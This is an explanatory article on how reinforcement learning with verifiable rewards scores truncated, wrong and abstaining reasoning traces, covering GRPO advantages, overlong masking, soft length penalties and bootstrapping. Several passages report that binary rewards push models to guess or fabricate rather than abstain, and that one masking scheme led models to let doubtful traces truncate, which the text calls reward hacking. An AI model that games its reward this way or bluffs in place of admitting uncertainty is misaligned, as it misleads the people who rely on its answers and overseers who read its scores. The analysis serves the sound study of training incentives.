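# Scoring truncated and overlong reasoning traces as wrong answers in reinforcement learning

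## How a reasoning trace is scored when it runs out of tokens

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it answers. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

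The check needs a final answer. Training runs limit the number of tokens in each attempt, so a long attempt can be cut off before it reaches one. Developers usually score that attempt as a wrong answer, and they usually do the same when an attempt ends by declaring the problem unanswerable.

### One problem, one training step

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. One example problem in the paper asks for the smallest possible value of x, given that the real numbers x and y satisfy x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. The equation describes a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius 6√2, so the answer is 11 − 6√2. People can write such expressions in many equivalent ways, and programs are bad at comparing them, so the team had a language model reword its problems until every answer was a whole number. The reworded version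 asks for k + m + n, where the original answer has the form k − m√n, which makes the reference answer 11 + 6 + 2 = 19.

At the start of a training step, the model samples, or generates, several separate responses to each problem, with enough randomness that they differ. Each response is one trace. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 traces per problem, as did DeepSeek-AI (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report that made this style of training popular. DeepSeek-AI used 32 problems per step, for a total of 512 traces.

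A model generates a reasoning trace one token at a time, each token being a word or a piece of a word. The trace ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the response as complete, or when it reaches the token budget, the maximum number of tokens allowed. In the second case, the software stops generation and the trace is truncated. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a common piece of training software, lists separate length statistics for traces that ended with an end-of-sequence token, along with the truncation rate, the share of traces that did not. The model can produce the end-of-sequence token at every position, so training can make stopping more or less likely, just as it can with any other token.

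A program called the verifier then compares the trace's final answer with the reference answer, 19. It takes the final answer from an agreed place, often a box at the end of the response, and ignores the working. For example, the *DAPO* appendix wrongly gives the original answer as 11 − 2√6, but the reference answer is still correct because 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. A trace that made the same mistake would earn full marks.

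The verdict then becomes a number. A binary correctness reward has two values, one for a correct final answer and one for everything else. The last step turns these rewards into an instruction for changing the model. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work on this subject, the software compares each trace with the other traces on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

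Here G is the number of traces in the group, r_i is the reward of trace i, and A_i is its group advantage. The advantage is the trace's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in traces with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in traces with a negative one, within limits on how far a single update may go. Every token in a trace gets the same advantage, so if a truncated trace contains 20,000 tokens of sound algebra, they all get the same negative advantage.

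### Four outcomes, two rewards

Suppose that of 16 traces on the circle problem four reach 19, six reach some other number, five run out of tokens, and one finishes by stating that the problem does not contain enough information. That last one is an abstention, a finished response that declines to give an answer. The scores come out like this:

| Outcome | Traces | Reward, 1/0 scale | Reward, 1/−1 scale | Group advantage on either scale |
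|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | 6 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Truncated | 5 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Abstaining | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

*F-GRPO* (2026) gives the general form of the reward, which is 1 for a correct response and either 0 or −1 for any other. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1 and 0, and Yu and colleagues used 1 and −1. Both scales produce the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. With one correct response and three failures, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43 on the 1/0 scale, compared with −0.5 and 0.87 on the 1/−1 scale. Some developers skip the division by the standard deviation, in which case the 1/−1 scale doubles the size of the update, but the three failures still receive equal advantages.

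Abstaining was a mistake in this example because the circle problem has an answer, but the rule doesn't take that into account. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses to one question, one that admits to not knowing and one that makes up an answer. A binary reward gives both −1. Both rewards equal the group average, so both advantages are zero and the update does not favour honesty over fabrication.

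When every trace on a problem fails, whether by hitting the budget without an answer or for another reason, the rewards are all equal and there is no signal to learn from. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) introduces the term "reward starvation" for this and warns that it can stall training if it recurs across many problems. Yu and colleagues discard any problem on which all 16 traces fail or all 16 succeed, and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Each mixed group contains at least one correct answer, so an abstention in it always scores lower than some other trace.

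Giving all three failures the same score is a convention, and some training set-ups don't follow it. In the experiments of *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the verifier read the last 300 characters of every response, whether or not it was complete, so a truncated trace could still earn a 1 if the right answer appeared there. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, and added a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags. A trace that ran out of tokens before closing those tags would presumably lose the format reward too, and so score lower than a correctly formatted wrong answer. Other developers remove truncated traces from the update (overlong filtering) or deduct points gradually as a trace nears the budget (a soft overlong penalty).

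### Why there is a budget at all

Training runs truncate traces, rather than letting them all finish, mostly to save time. In the standard synchronous set-up, the update cannot begin until the last trace of the batch is done, so the processors that handled short traces sit idle until then. Trace lengths are very uneven. *SortedRL* (2026) describes a batch of 512 traces in which 80% finished within about 3,000 tokens, while 5% could run all the way to the limit.

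Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) report in *TAILROLL* that generating traces took 50% to 76% of each training step in their workloads, and that the share rose with response length. Processors were idle for 17% to 57% of the generation time. In every workload, the longest response determined how long the step took. Even a scheduler given every response length in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's time, so a step can be shortened only by generating the longest response faster or stopping it early. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that generation took 64% to 82% of step time, a share that also grew with the maximum length.

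Long traces also use more memory, because the processor stores data for each token (the key-value cache) while a trace is in progress. A few very long traces can take up space that many short ones could have used. A limit is needed in any case, because a model can get stuck repeating itself and never produce an end-of-sequence token.

Token budgets vary widely with the computing power a team has. *PAEC* (2026) describes training with 3,072 tokens because of limited computing power, and about a tenth of the traces were truncated at the start of training. Yu and colleagues allowed 20,480. DeepSeek-AI allowed 32,768 for most of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run and 65,536 towards the end. A low budget can cut off many traces when the starting model already writes at length. In one run that He and colleagues began at roughly 8,000 tokens, with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about 40% of the first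 traces failed to finish. They accepted this because starting at 8,000 and moving up later saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps, compared with a budget of 16,000 from the beginning.

So truncated traces are a normal product of training, and the software has to score them. Correctness depends on the final answer, which a truncated trace usually lacks. The trace might have been two lines away from 19, heading for 23, or going round in circles. He et al. assign 0 because the outcome "can not be derived from the response", while acknowledging that the full response might have been correct. The 0 therefore records that no answer arrived in time, but the update uses it as a score for the reasoning.

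It is hard to tell from the training data alone how often marking a truncated trace wrong is unfair, but more computation can give an estimate. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) truncated traces from two models with about 30 billion parameters each, generated new continuations, and counted how many reached the right answer. A substantial fraction of the traces originally marked wrong contained reasoning that was on the way to a correct solution, while some short traces had earned the full reward with what was probably a guess. However, Yu and colleagues observed that excessively long traces often degenerate into gibberish and repeated words, so although scoring truncation as failure is crude, many of the traces it penalizes probably deserve it.

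### Problems with a missing premise

Unlike the circle problem, many questions that people put to a model have no answer, often because somebody left out a detail. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a missing-premise problem as one where the full set of conditions fixes exactly one valid answer, but removing one condition means there is no longer exactly one. Many of its examples are built from school arithmetic. In one, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in a week. The answer is 540, but if the length of the sprints is left out, a model can't work out the answer however long it reasons.

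The sensible response is to say that the length of a sprint is missing, and perhaps ask for it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) counts any such response as abstention, whether it is "I don't know", a hedge or a request for clarification. The trace must end there to be scored that way. A trace that mentions the missing length after 200 tokens but then tries sprint lengths until the budget runs out is still truncated. Several groups, including Fan's and Tsvilodub's, have found that reasoning models tend to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

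Rewarding only correct answers may teach models to guess, or to keep going, instead of saying that no answer exists. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticizes benchmarks that grade this way because they reward a bluff over an admission of uncertainty. A guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than an abstention, which always gets nothing. Training with a binary correctness reward uses the same grading to change the model.

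That hypothesis has several steps, and evidence for one step does not support the next. The reward formulas show that wrong, truncated and abstaining traces get the same score. Working out what the training objective favours as a result requires a derivation. Finding out whether real models move in that direction requires experiments, ideally training runs that differ only in the scoring, though small controlled runs may not behave like full-scale ones.

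Each of the 17,000 problems in the *DAPO* dataset has a whole-number answer, so a model trained on it meets few problems, if any, where it should abstain. Filtering also tends to remove faulty problems that slip into a dataset. He and colleagues, for example, remove any problem that the starting model never solves. If such training makes a model worse at spotting a missing premise, the model must be carrying over habits it formed on problems that had all their premises. Other parts of its training could produce the same habits, and the best test of the reward's contribution is to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes.

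The hypothesis also has a problem: how the scoring could encourage endless working is harder to explain than how it could encourage guessing. A trace that works until the token budget runs out earns no reward, and the update makes it less likely whenever another trace in its group got the answer right.

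## What the training objective favours when unfinished counts as wrong

Scoring truncated traces as wrong gives the model no reward when it runs out of tokens. Mathematically, this discourages endless reasoning on problems the model sometimes solves, but not on problems it never solves.

### Two ways to raise the reward

He and colleagues show this with a short derivation. Let x be a problem, y a trace, |y| the length the trace would reach if nothing stopped it, and T the token budget. The reward r(x, y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A trace longer than T always gets 0, so multiplying its reward by an indicator that is 1 when |y| ≤ T and 0 otherwise changes nothing:

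$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{|y|\le T\}\big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over all traces the model might produce for x. Now let p(x) be the probability that a trace finishes within the budget, and assume it is above zero. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns the right-hand side into an average over finished traces only:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = p(x)\cdot \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\;\big|\;|y|\le T\big] = p(x)\,a(x)$$

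The last factor, a(x), is the accuracy among finished traces. The training objective is the average of p(x)a(x) over all problems.

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its traces on a problem and gets half of those right, for an average reward of 0.30. It can reach 0.40 either by finishing 80% of its traces at the same accuracy or by raising its accuracy to two thirds while still finishing 60%. The objective rewards both changes equally. Even if accuracy fell to 45%, finishing every trace would raise the average reward to 0.45. He et al. saw a milder version of this early in one run, when the average reward rose while accuracy among finished traces fell.

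Finishing matters more as the budget gets tighter. A small rise in the finishing rate increases the reward in proportion to a(x), while a small rise in accuracy increases it in proportion to p(x). If only 30% of traces finish and half of those are right, an extra percentage point of finishing raises the reward more than an extra point of accuracy. *PAEC* describes the effect of its 3,072-token budget as an implicit selection pressure against excessively long responses.

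But if a(x) is zero, finishing adds no reward. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) offer some support for the idea that the pressure to finish depends on the reward for finishing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, they trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace. Two of their three rewards gave partial credit for overlapping words, and under both the truncation rate fell to about 1% by the end of every run. The third gave credit only for an exact match, so most finished answers received the same zero as a truncated trace. Its three runs ended with truncation rates of 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6%. The researchers propose that the token limit acted as a hidden length penalty, but they did not vary the limit and describe the evidence as correlational.

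The same product can account for abstentions. If g(x) is the share of finished traces that contain an answer, and c(x) is the accuracy of those answers, then a(x) = g(x)c(x), and the average reward is p(x)g(x)c(x). It rises when the model finishes more often, abstains less often or answers more accurately.

### A group of eight

The same pattern appears in the advantages for a single update. Suppose the model samples eight traces on a problem: three correct, two wrong and three truncated. With 1/0 rewards, the average is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct trace has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29. Each of the five wrong or truncated traces has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77.

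Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for a group of N traces with k correct:

$$A = \begin{cases} \sqrt{(N-k)/k} & \text{for a correct trace} \\ -\sqrt{k/(N-k)} & \text{for any other trace} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives every failed trace in a group the same advantage, regardless of how it failed. If one of the two wrong answers becomes an abstention, k is still 3 and all eight advantages stay the same. If it becomes a lucky guess instead, k rises to 4 and that trace's advantage goes from −0.77 to +1.00.

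| Group of eight | Advantage of correct traces | Advantage of all others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, 2 wrong, 3 truncated | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 3 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstaining, 3 truncated | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 correct, 1 wrong, 3 truncated | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 correct, any mix of failures | – | 0 |

The penalty for truncation is also smaller on harder problems, where a model is more likely to run out of tokens. When seven of the eight traces are correct, the one failure gets −2.65, but when only one is correct, each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

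### Guessing, continuing and abstaining

Partway through a trace, a model can answer now, keep reasoning or abstain. Suppose an answer given now would be right with probability g. If the model continues, it finishes within the budget with probability f, and if it finishes, its answer is right with probability q. The expected rewards are g for answering now, f × q for continuing and 0 for abstaining.

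*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer. If a wrong answer instead lost one point and an abstention scored zero, guessing would have a higher expected score than abstaining only when the guess was more likely right than wrong.

Whether guessing or continuing is better depends on how much of the budget is left. Suppose that 5,000 tokens into the circle problem, a guess would be right 20% of the time, while further reasoning would finish within the budget 90% of the time and then be right 70% of the time. Continuing has an expected reward of 0.63, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Close to the limit, the chance of finishing might fall to 20%, which reduces the expected reward for continuing to 0.14 and makes guessing better. The reward has no per-token penalty, so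 it discourages exceeding the budget but not using most of it.

Suppose the training data mistakenly includes the problem about James's sprints without the length of a sprint, but with its original answer, 540 metres. A model that assumes 60-metre sprints gets a reward of 1. If it makes that assumption one time in ten, guessing earns 0.1 on average, while pointing out the missing length earns 0, so the reward favours inventing a length.

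Training samples traces and reinforces the ones that score above average, which usually pushes the model in the same direction as calculating these payoffs would. Suppose that on some problem a model guesses early in 30% of its traces and is right in 20% of those, reasons at length in 60% and is right in 30% of those, and abstains in the remaining 10%. The average reward is 0.24. Early guesses average 0.04 below that, long reasoning averages 0.06 above it, and abstentions score 0.24 below it. The update favours long reasoning, slightly discourages guessing, and discourages abstaining most.

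Real training data contain rewarded guesses. The NVIDIA paper *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* reports an experiment in which models rewrote the last tenth of the reasoning in short, correct traces on hard problems. The new endings were right only about 74% of the time on average, though the original traces had all earned the full reward.

### When every trace fails

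If none of the eight traces is correct, all the advantages are zero. A trace that identifies a missing premise after 200 tokens and stops gets the same zero advantage as one that repeats itself until the budget runs out. So the reward neither discourages nor encourages endless reasoning on an unsolvable problem.

The same thing can happen on solvable problems when the budget is too small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a first attempt at a number puzzle with a limit of 256 tokens. Every trace was truncated and failed, so the model had nothing to learn from. By the third version, the limit was 1,024 tokens, the truncation rate was about 3%, and the reward had reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

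A zero advantage removes only the part of the update that comes from the reward. Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO with such a penalty on four olympiad problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could not solve. They report that the model soon converged to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. This shortening came from the penalty rather than the reward, probably because short outputs incur a smaller penalty. The caption to their plot mentions only the minimum length, so it isn't clear how far the typical trace shrank.

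He et al. avoid the issue by using no KL penalty and dropping groups in which every advantage is zero. In a run like theirs, an unsolvable problem has no direct effect on the model. The model can still change how it handles such problems, because updates on other problems alter the same parameters. Any habit of working on them indefinitely would have to come from those updates or from a part of the training method other than the 1/0 reward.

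### Dividing the loss by length

One candidate is the way the original GRPO formula divides each trace's contribution by its length before averaging over traces. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalises long failures too lightly.

Without the division, the update pushes the log-probability of the whole trace up or down in proportion to its advantage. With it, the push is proportional to the advantage divided by the length. In the second group of eight from the table, with some plausible lengths, the effect looks like this:

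| Trace | Length in tokens | Advantage | Advantage per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | +1.29 | +0.65 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −0.77 | −0.39 |
| Truncated | 8,000 | −0.77 | −0.10 |
| Abstaining | 500 | −0.77 | −1.55 |

Dividing by length gives truncated traces the mildest penalty of all the failures, because they are the longest possible. An abstention after 500 tokens gets a penalty 16 times as large. Among correct traces, the same division favours the short ones.

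Liu and colleagues tested the argument by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school competition problems, once with GRPO and once with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. However, Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation as well as the division by length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. The team also found division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm GRPO was adapted from, although the PPO formula doesn't include it.

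*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and reports that models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer responses than models trained only on correct ones. That fits the argument, but it shows the effect of including incorrect ones, not of dividing by length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reran its experiments with the corrected formula and found the same trends in accuracy, so the bias may affect length more than accuracy.

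Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer trace has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. This is true of the loss value, which starts out the same for a failed trace of any length. But training updates the model using the gradient, and each token's contribution to the gradient still shrinks as the trace gets longer, so the bias remains.

How much this bias explains depends on the training run. The bias acts only when the advantage is nonzero, so it has no effect on a problem where every trace fails. The DAPO team and He and colleagues have also removed it by averaging over all the tokens in a batch, which gives every token the same weight regardless of the length of its trace. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of averaging and found that averaging over the batch helped models that had only been pretrained but did little for models that had already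 had further training.

### The stop token and never-solved problems

Fatemi and colleagues explain why failure leads to longer responses partly through the end-of-sequence token. When a finished trace has a negative advantage, the update lowers the probability of every token in it, including the end-of-sequence token. They conclude that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses.

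Their proof assumes that a trace ends with this token, but a truncated trace does not. At each position in a truncated trace, the model sampled some other token instead of stopping. Penalising that token shifts a little probability to the alternatives, including stopping. In the group of eight, the two wrong answers therefore push the probability of stopping down, the three correct answers push it up, and the three truncated traces push it up slightly.

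The argument does apply to abstentions. If a trace ends just after stating that the sprint length is missing, and another trace in the group earns a reward, the update makes the model less likely to stop at that point. It may well continue reasoning instead, depending on what else it tends to write there. This is the most direct way the scoring rule could make a model keep reasoning after identifying a gap. It can happen only if the model abstains on problems where some of its other traces succeed, a case Fatemi and colleagues did not test.

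They did study problems that a model never solves, using PPO instead of GRPO. PPO doesn't compare traces within a group. It trains a second network, the value network, to predict the eventual reward from each point in a trace, and the advantages depend on how the outcome differs from the prediction. Let R be the gap between the final reward and the last prediction. PPO passes this gap back along the trace, multiplying it by a factor λ at each step. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the last token receives all of R, the one before it 0.95R, and a token 100 places earlier less than 1%. In a long trace these shares add up to R/(1 − λ), or 20R, however long the trace is. Averaging over T tokens gives

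$$\text{average advantage} \approx \frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

For R = −0.5, that comes to −0.01 in a trace of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 in one of 10,000. Longer failures receive a smaller penalty, and this can be true even when every trace fails, because PPO has no group average to cancel the reward.

The result requires λ to be less than 1, because at λ = 1 every token receives the full R and the advantage no longer shrinks with length. The predictions must also barely change from one token to the next, because the theorem's allowance for such changes does not shrink as the trace gets longer. For a 10,000-token trace with R = −0.5, the length effect is certain to dominate only if neighbouring predictions differ by less than 0.00005.

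The value network must also keep overestimating the reward. If a problem always yielded −0.5 and the network had learned to predict −0.5, R would be zero. Fatemi and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice, because a penalty on changing the value network keeps its predictions between zero and the true reward.

Under PPO, the reward for failure has to be negative to create pressure towards longer traces. If failures score 0 and the value network predicts 0, the reward matches the prediction and there is no such pressure. Scoring failures 0 rather than −1 can therefore matter under PPO, but it makes no difference under GRPO.

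In the experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on four olympiad problems it had consistently failed, with a limit of 20,000 tokens. The loss fell while its responses grew longer, as the theorem predicts. The rewards were unusual: 1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer, so truncated traces would mostly have scored lower than wrong answers. The paper describes the reward in this run as a constant −0.5, which implies that the model was finishing its traces and boxing wrong answers. This one small run is therefore evidence that repeated failure can go with longer finished responses, but it shows little about reasoning that never ends.

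The same paper reports the opposite trend on problems that the model could sometimes solve. Responses became shorter as accuracy improved on three sets of four competition problems, which the starting model solved between 16% and 37.5% of the time. This happened under both PPO and GRPO.

### When zero is the right score

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that a truncated trace is worth zero. Reinforcement learning researchers studied how to value truncated attempts before language models had reasoning traces. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of time limit on an episode, or attempt at a task. The limit may be part of the task, as in a ten-minute game, or it may exist only for convenience in training, as when researchers restart a simulated robot every few hundred steps to give it more varied experience.

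If the limit is part of the task, nothing that would have happened later counts, and the value of whatever comes after the limit is zero. If the limit is only a convenience, zero is a mistake, because the agent could have gone on to earn more. Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of that future reward, a step known as bootstrapping:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

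Here r is the reward just received, v̂(s′) is the estimated value of the state the agent has reached, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards.

They illustrate the difference with a small grid that has a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. The agent loses a point for each move, and training episodes last at most three steps. An agent that treats the time limit as a real ending learns to head for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time. With bootstrapping, the agent learns to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere on the grid, even though the longest trips don't fit in a training episode. In a harder test, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

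Reinforcement learning software still distinguishes real endings from truncations. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for computing advantages, uses a value of zero after a real ending and a user-supplied estimate after a truncation. In language models, the real ending is the end-of-sequence token. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model largely sets the length of its own episodes, whereas in classic reinforcement learning the environment usually decides when an episode ends.

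Zero is the right reward for a truncated trace if the same limit applies when people use the model. A user whose model stops at 8,000 tokens without an answer gets nothing, however good the reasoning was. Zero also makes sense when the developer wants to enforce a shorter limit. The survey describes ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to responses over the limit and tightens the limit each round, so the model learns to compress its reasoning.

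If the model will have more room in use than it had in training, the right reward for a truncated trace is the probability that it would reach a correct answer within the larger limit. For example, if each of the three truncated traces in the first group of eight had a 60% chance of success with a larger budget, giving them 0.6 instead of 0 would raise the group average to 0.6. Their advantage would rise from −0.77 to zero, and that of the two wrong answers would fall from −0.77 to −1.55. The break-even point is 60% because that is the accuracy of the five traces that finished. If the truncated traces had a better chance than that, the update should encourage them.

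GRPO has no value network to supply such an estimate, but a developer can get the estimate by sampling. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* samples eight new endings for each trace and uses their average score as the reward. A model with 30 billion parameters trained this way scored 95.4% on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 91.5% under ordinary GRPO. Keeping only the first half of the reasoning before sampling new endings gave a score of 94.8%, almost as good as keeping 90%. When the researchers kept a quarter or less, the model got worse. They explain that the estimate becomes noisy when the cut comes too early, and that with no reasoning kept it would only measure how hard the problem is. Their method re-scores every trace, so the gain doesn't show how much would come from treating truncated ones more fairly.

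When a time limit is real, the best action can depend on how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues therefore argue that the agent should have the remaining time as an input, although the elapsed time is enough if the limit never changes. A language model's context in principle provides the elapsed time, since it contains everything the model has written. But He and colleagues raised the budget partway through training, and unless the prompt states the current budget, the context 7,000 tokens into a trace doesn't show whether the model should finish or continue.

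Bootstrapping would not solve the missing-premise case. If a problem has no correct answer for the verifier to accept, the chance of success after the cut-off is zero, however large the token budget. Bootstrapping would then correctly value the truncated trace at zero, but stopping early to say what is missing would also be worth zero.

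## How masking, soft penalties and partial credit change the score

Instead of scoring a truncated trace as a wrong answer, developers can leave it out of the update, start deducting points before it reaches the limit, or give it partial credit for the work it contains. These alternatives change how running out of tokens compares with answering wrongly, but not how abstaining compares with answering wrongly.

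The group of eight from the previous section has three correct traces, two wrong ones and three truncated ones. Under a plain binary reward, each correct trace has an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five has −0.77.

### Masking before or after the average

Overlong filtering, or masking, sets the advantage of every truncated trace to zero, so its tokens add nothing to the policy loss. *DAPO* argues that without masking, sound reasoning can be penalized only for its length, which may give the model a misleading training signal about whether the reasoning was valid.

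That definition leaves open whether truncated traces still count towards the group average. He and colleagues tried both versions, which share one formula:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)} & \text{if } |y_i| \le T \\ 0 & \text{if } |y_i| > T \end{cases}$$

If masking comes before the average, R contains only the rewards of finished traces. If it comes after, R contains all the rewards, including a 0 for each truncated trace.

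In the group of eight, masking the truncated traces before computing the average leaves five traces, three of them correct. Their average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct trace gets an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22. Masking after the average doesn't change the advantages of the finished traces, which stay at +1.29 for correct and −0.77 for wrong. The truncated traces get 0 either way. *DAPO* describes its filter as masking the loss of truncated samples. Read literally, this means masking after the average, because the software computes the advantages before the loss.

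The two versions can also differ in whether a group provides any training signal. Suppose three traces are correct and the other five run out of tokens. Masking before the average leaves three equal rewards, so all the advantages are zero. Masking after the average still gives each correct trace an advantage of +1.29.

### The bias in each version

The average reward on a problem is p × a, where p is the share of traces that finish and a is the accuracy among those. Suppose the software subtracts a baseline b from each reward and then updates on finished traces only. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation and the noise in a small group, the expected update is

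$$\nabla(pa) - b\,\nabla p = p\,\nabla a + (a-b)\,\nabla p$$

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The first term on the right pushes the model to be more accurate, and the second pushes it to finish. Without masking, the second term is a∇p. Masking before taking the average makes the baseline a and removes the second term. Masking after taking the average makes the baseline p × a and reduces the second term to a(1 − p)∇p.

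| Version | Weight on accuracy | Weight on finishing | Weight on finishing in the group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | p | a | 0.60 |
| Masking after the average | p | a(1 − p) | 0.23 |
| Masking before the average | p | 0 | 0 |

Masking before the average therefore trains the model for accuracy among the traces it finishes, regardless of how many it finishes. A model can raise that accuracy by solving more problems or by letting doubtful attempts run out of tokens. If the two wrong traces in the group had been truncated, accuracy among finished traces would have risen from 60% to 100% with no more correct answers. In their run with this version, He and colleagues saw the truncation rate climb and called it a form of reward hacking.

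Masking after the average has a milder bias in the other direction. The advantages no longer add up to zero (in the example, they add up to +2.32), so the update makes finished traces more likely as a group, partly because they finished rather than because they were right. This bias is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks as truncation becomes rarer.

Either version penalises running out of tokens less than abstaining. In the problem about James's sprints, the length of a sprint is missing but 540 metres is still recorded as the answer. If some traces guess 60-metre sprints and earn the reward, a trace that points out the gap and stops has a negative advantage, while one that notices the gap but tries sprint lengths until the budget runs out has an advantage of zero. Without masking, the two would have equal advantages. If no trace gets the recorded answer, masking makes no difference.

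### Masking only some truncated traces

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, propose a compromise for models that write code. They compute the ordinary group advantage and set it to zero only if a trace meets four conditions. It must have reached the maximum length. It must be "non-incorrect", meaning correct or incomplete. Its last 128 tokens must differ from the 128 before them. Finally, a random draw must select it, with probability ρ:

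$$A_i' = A_i \cdot \big(1 - \mathbf{1}\{|y_i| = T,\ \text{non-incorrect},\ \text{not repeating},\ u < \rho\}\big)$$

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This is a partial form of masking after the average. With ρ at 0.3, one of the shares they tried, a truncated trace in the group of eight keeps its −0.77 seven times in ten and gets 0 otherwise, for an average of −0.54. A trace that has fallen into a loop keeps the full −0.77.

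The repetition check seems likely to miss many loops. If it compares the two stretches token by token, it catches only loops whose length divides evenly into 128. A 100-token paragraph repeated word for word would not line up with itself 128 tokens later, so the trace would count as not repeating. Oddly, the second condition also means the mask can remove the positive advantage of a trace that has already written a correct program when it hits the limit.

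Abstentions finish before the limit, so this mask never applies to them.

### The soft overlong penalty

Masking removes the penalty for running out. A soft overlong penalty brings it forward, so that a trace starts losing points before the limit. *DAPO* sets an expected maximum of 16,384 tokens and allows another 4,096 before truncation at 20,480. The length term is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

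The software adds this to the correctness reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

| Trace | Correctness | Length term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, finishing on the last allowed token | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong or abstaining, 10,000 tokens | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong or abstaining, 18,432 tokens | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
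| Truncated at 20,480 tokens | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A truncated trace now scores below a short wrong answer. If all the finished traces in the group of eight are shorter than 16,384 tokens, the average reward is −0.625 and the standard deviation is 1.32. Correct traces get +1.23, wrong ones −0.28 and truncated ones −1.04. The penalty for a wrong answer is about a third of its previous size, because the truncated traces have lowered the average, bringing it closer to the reward for a wrong answer.

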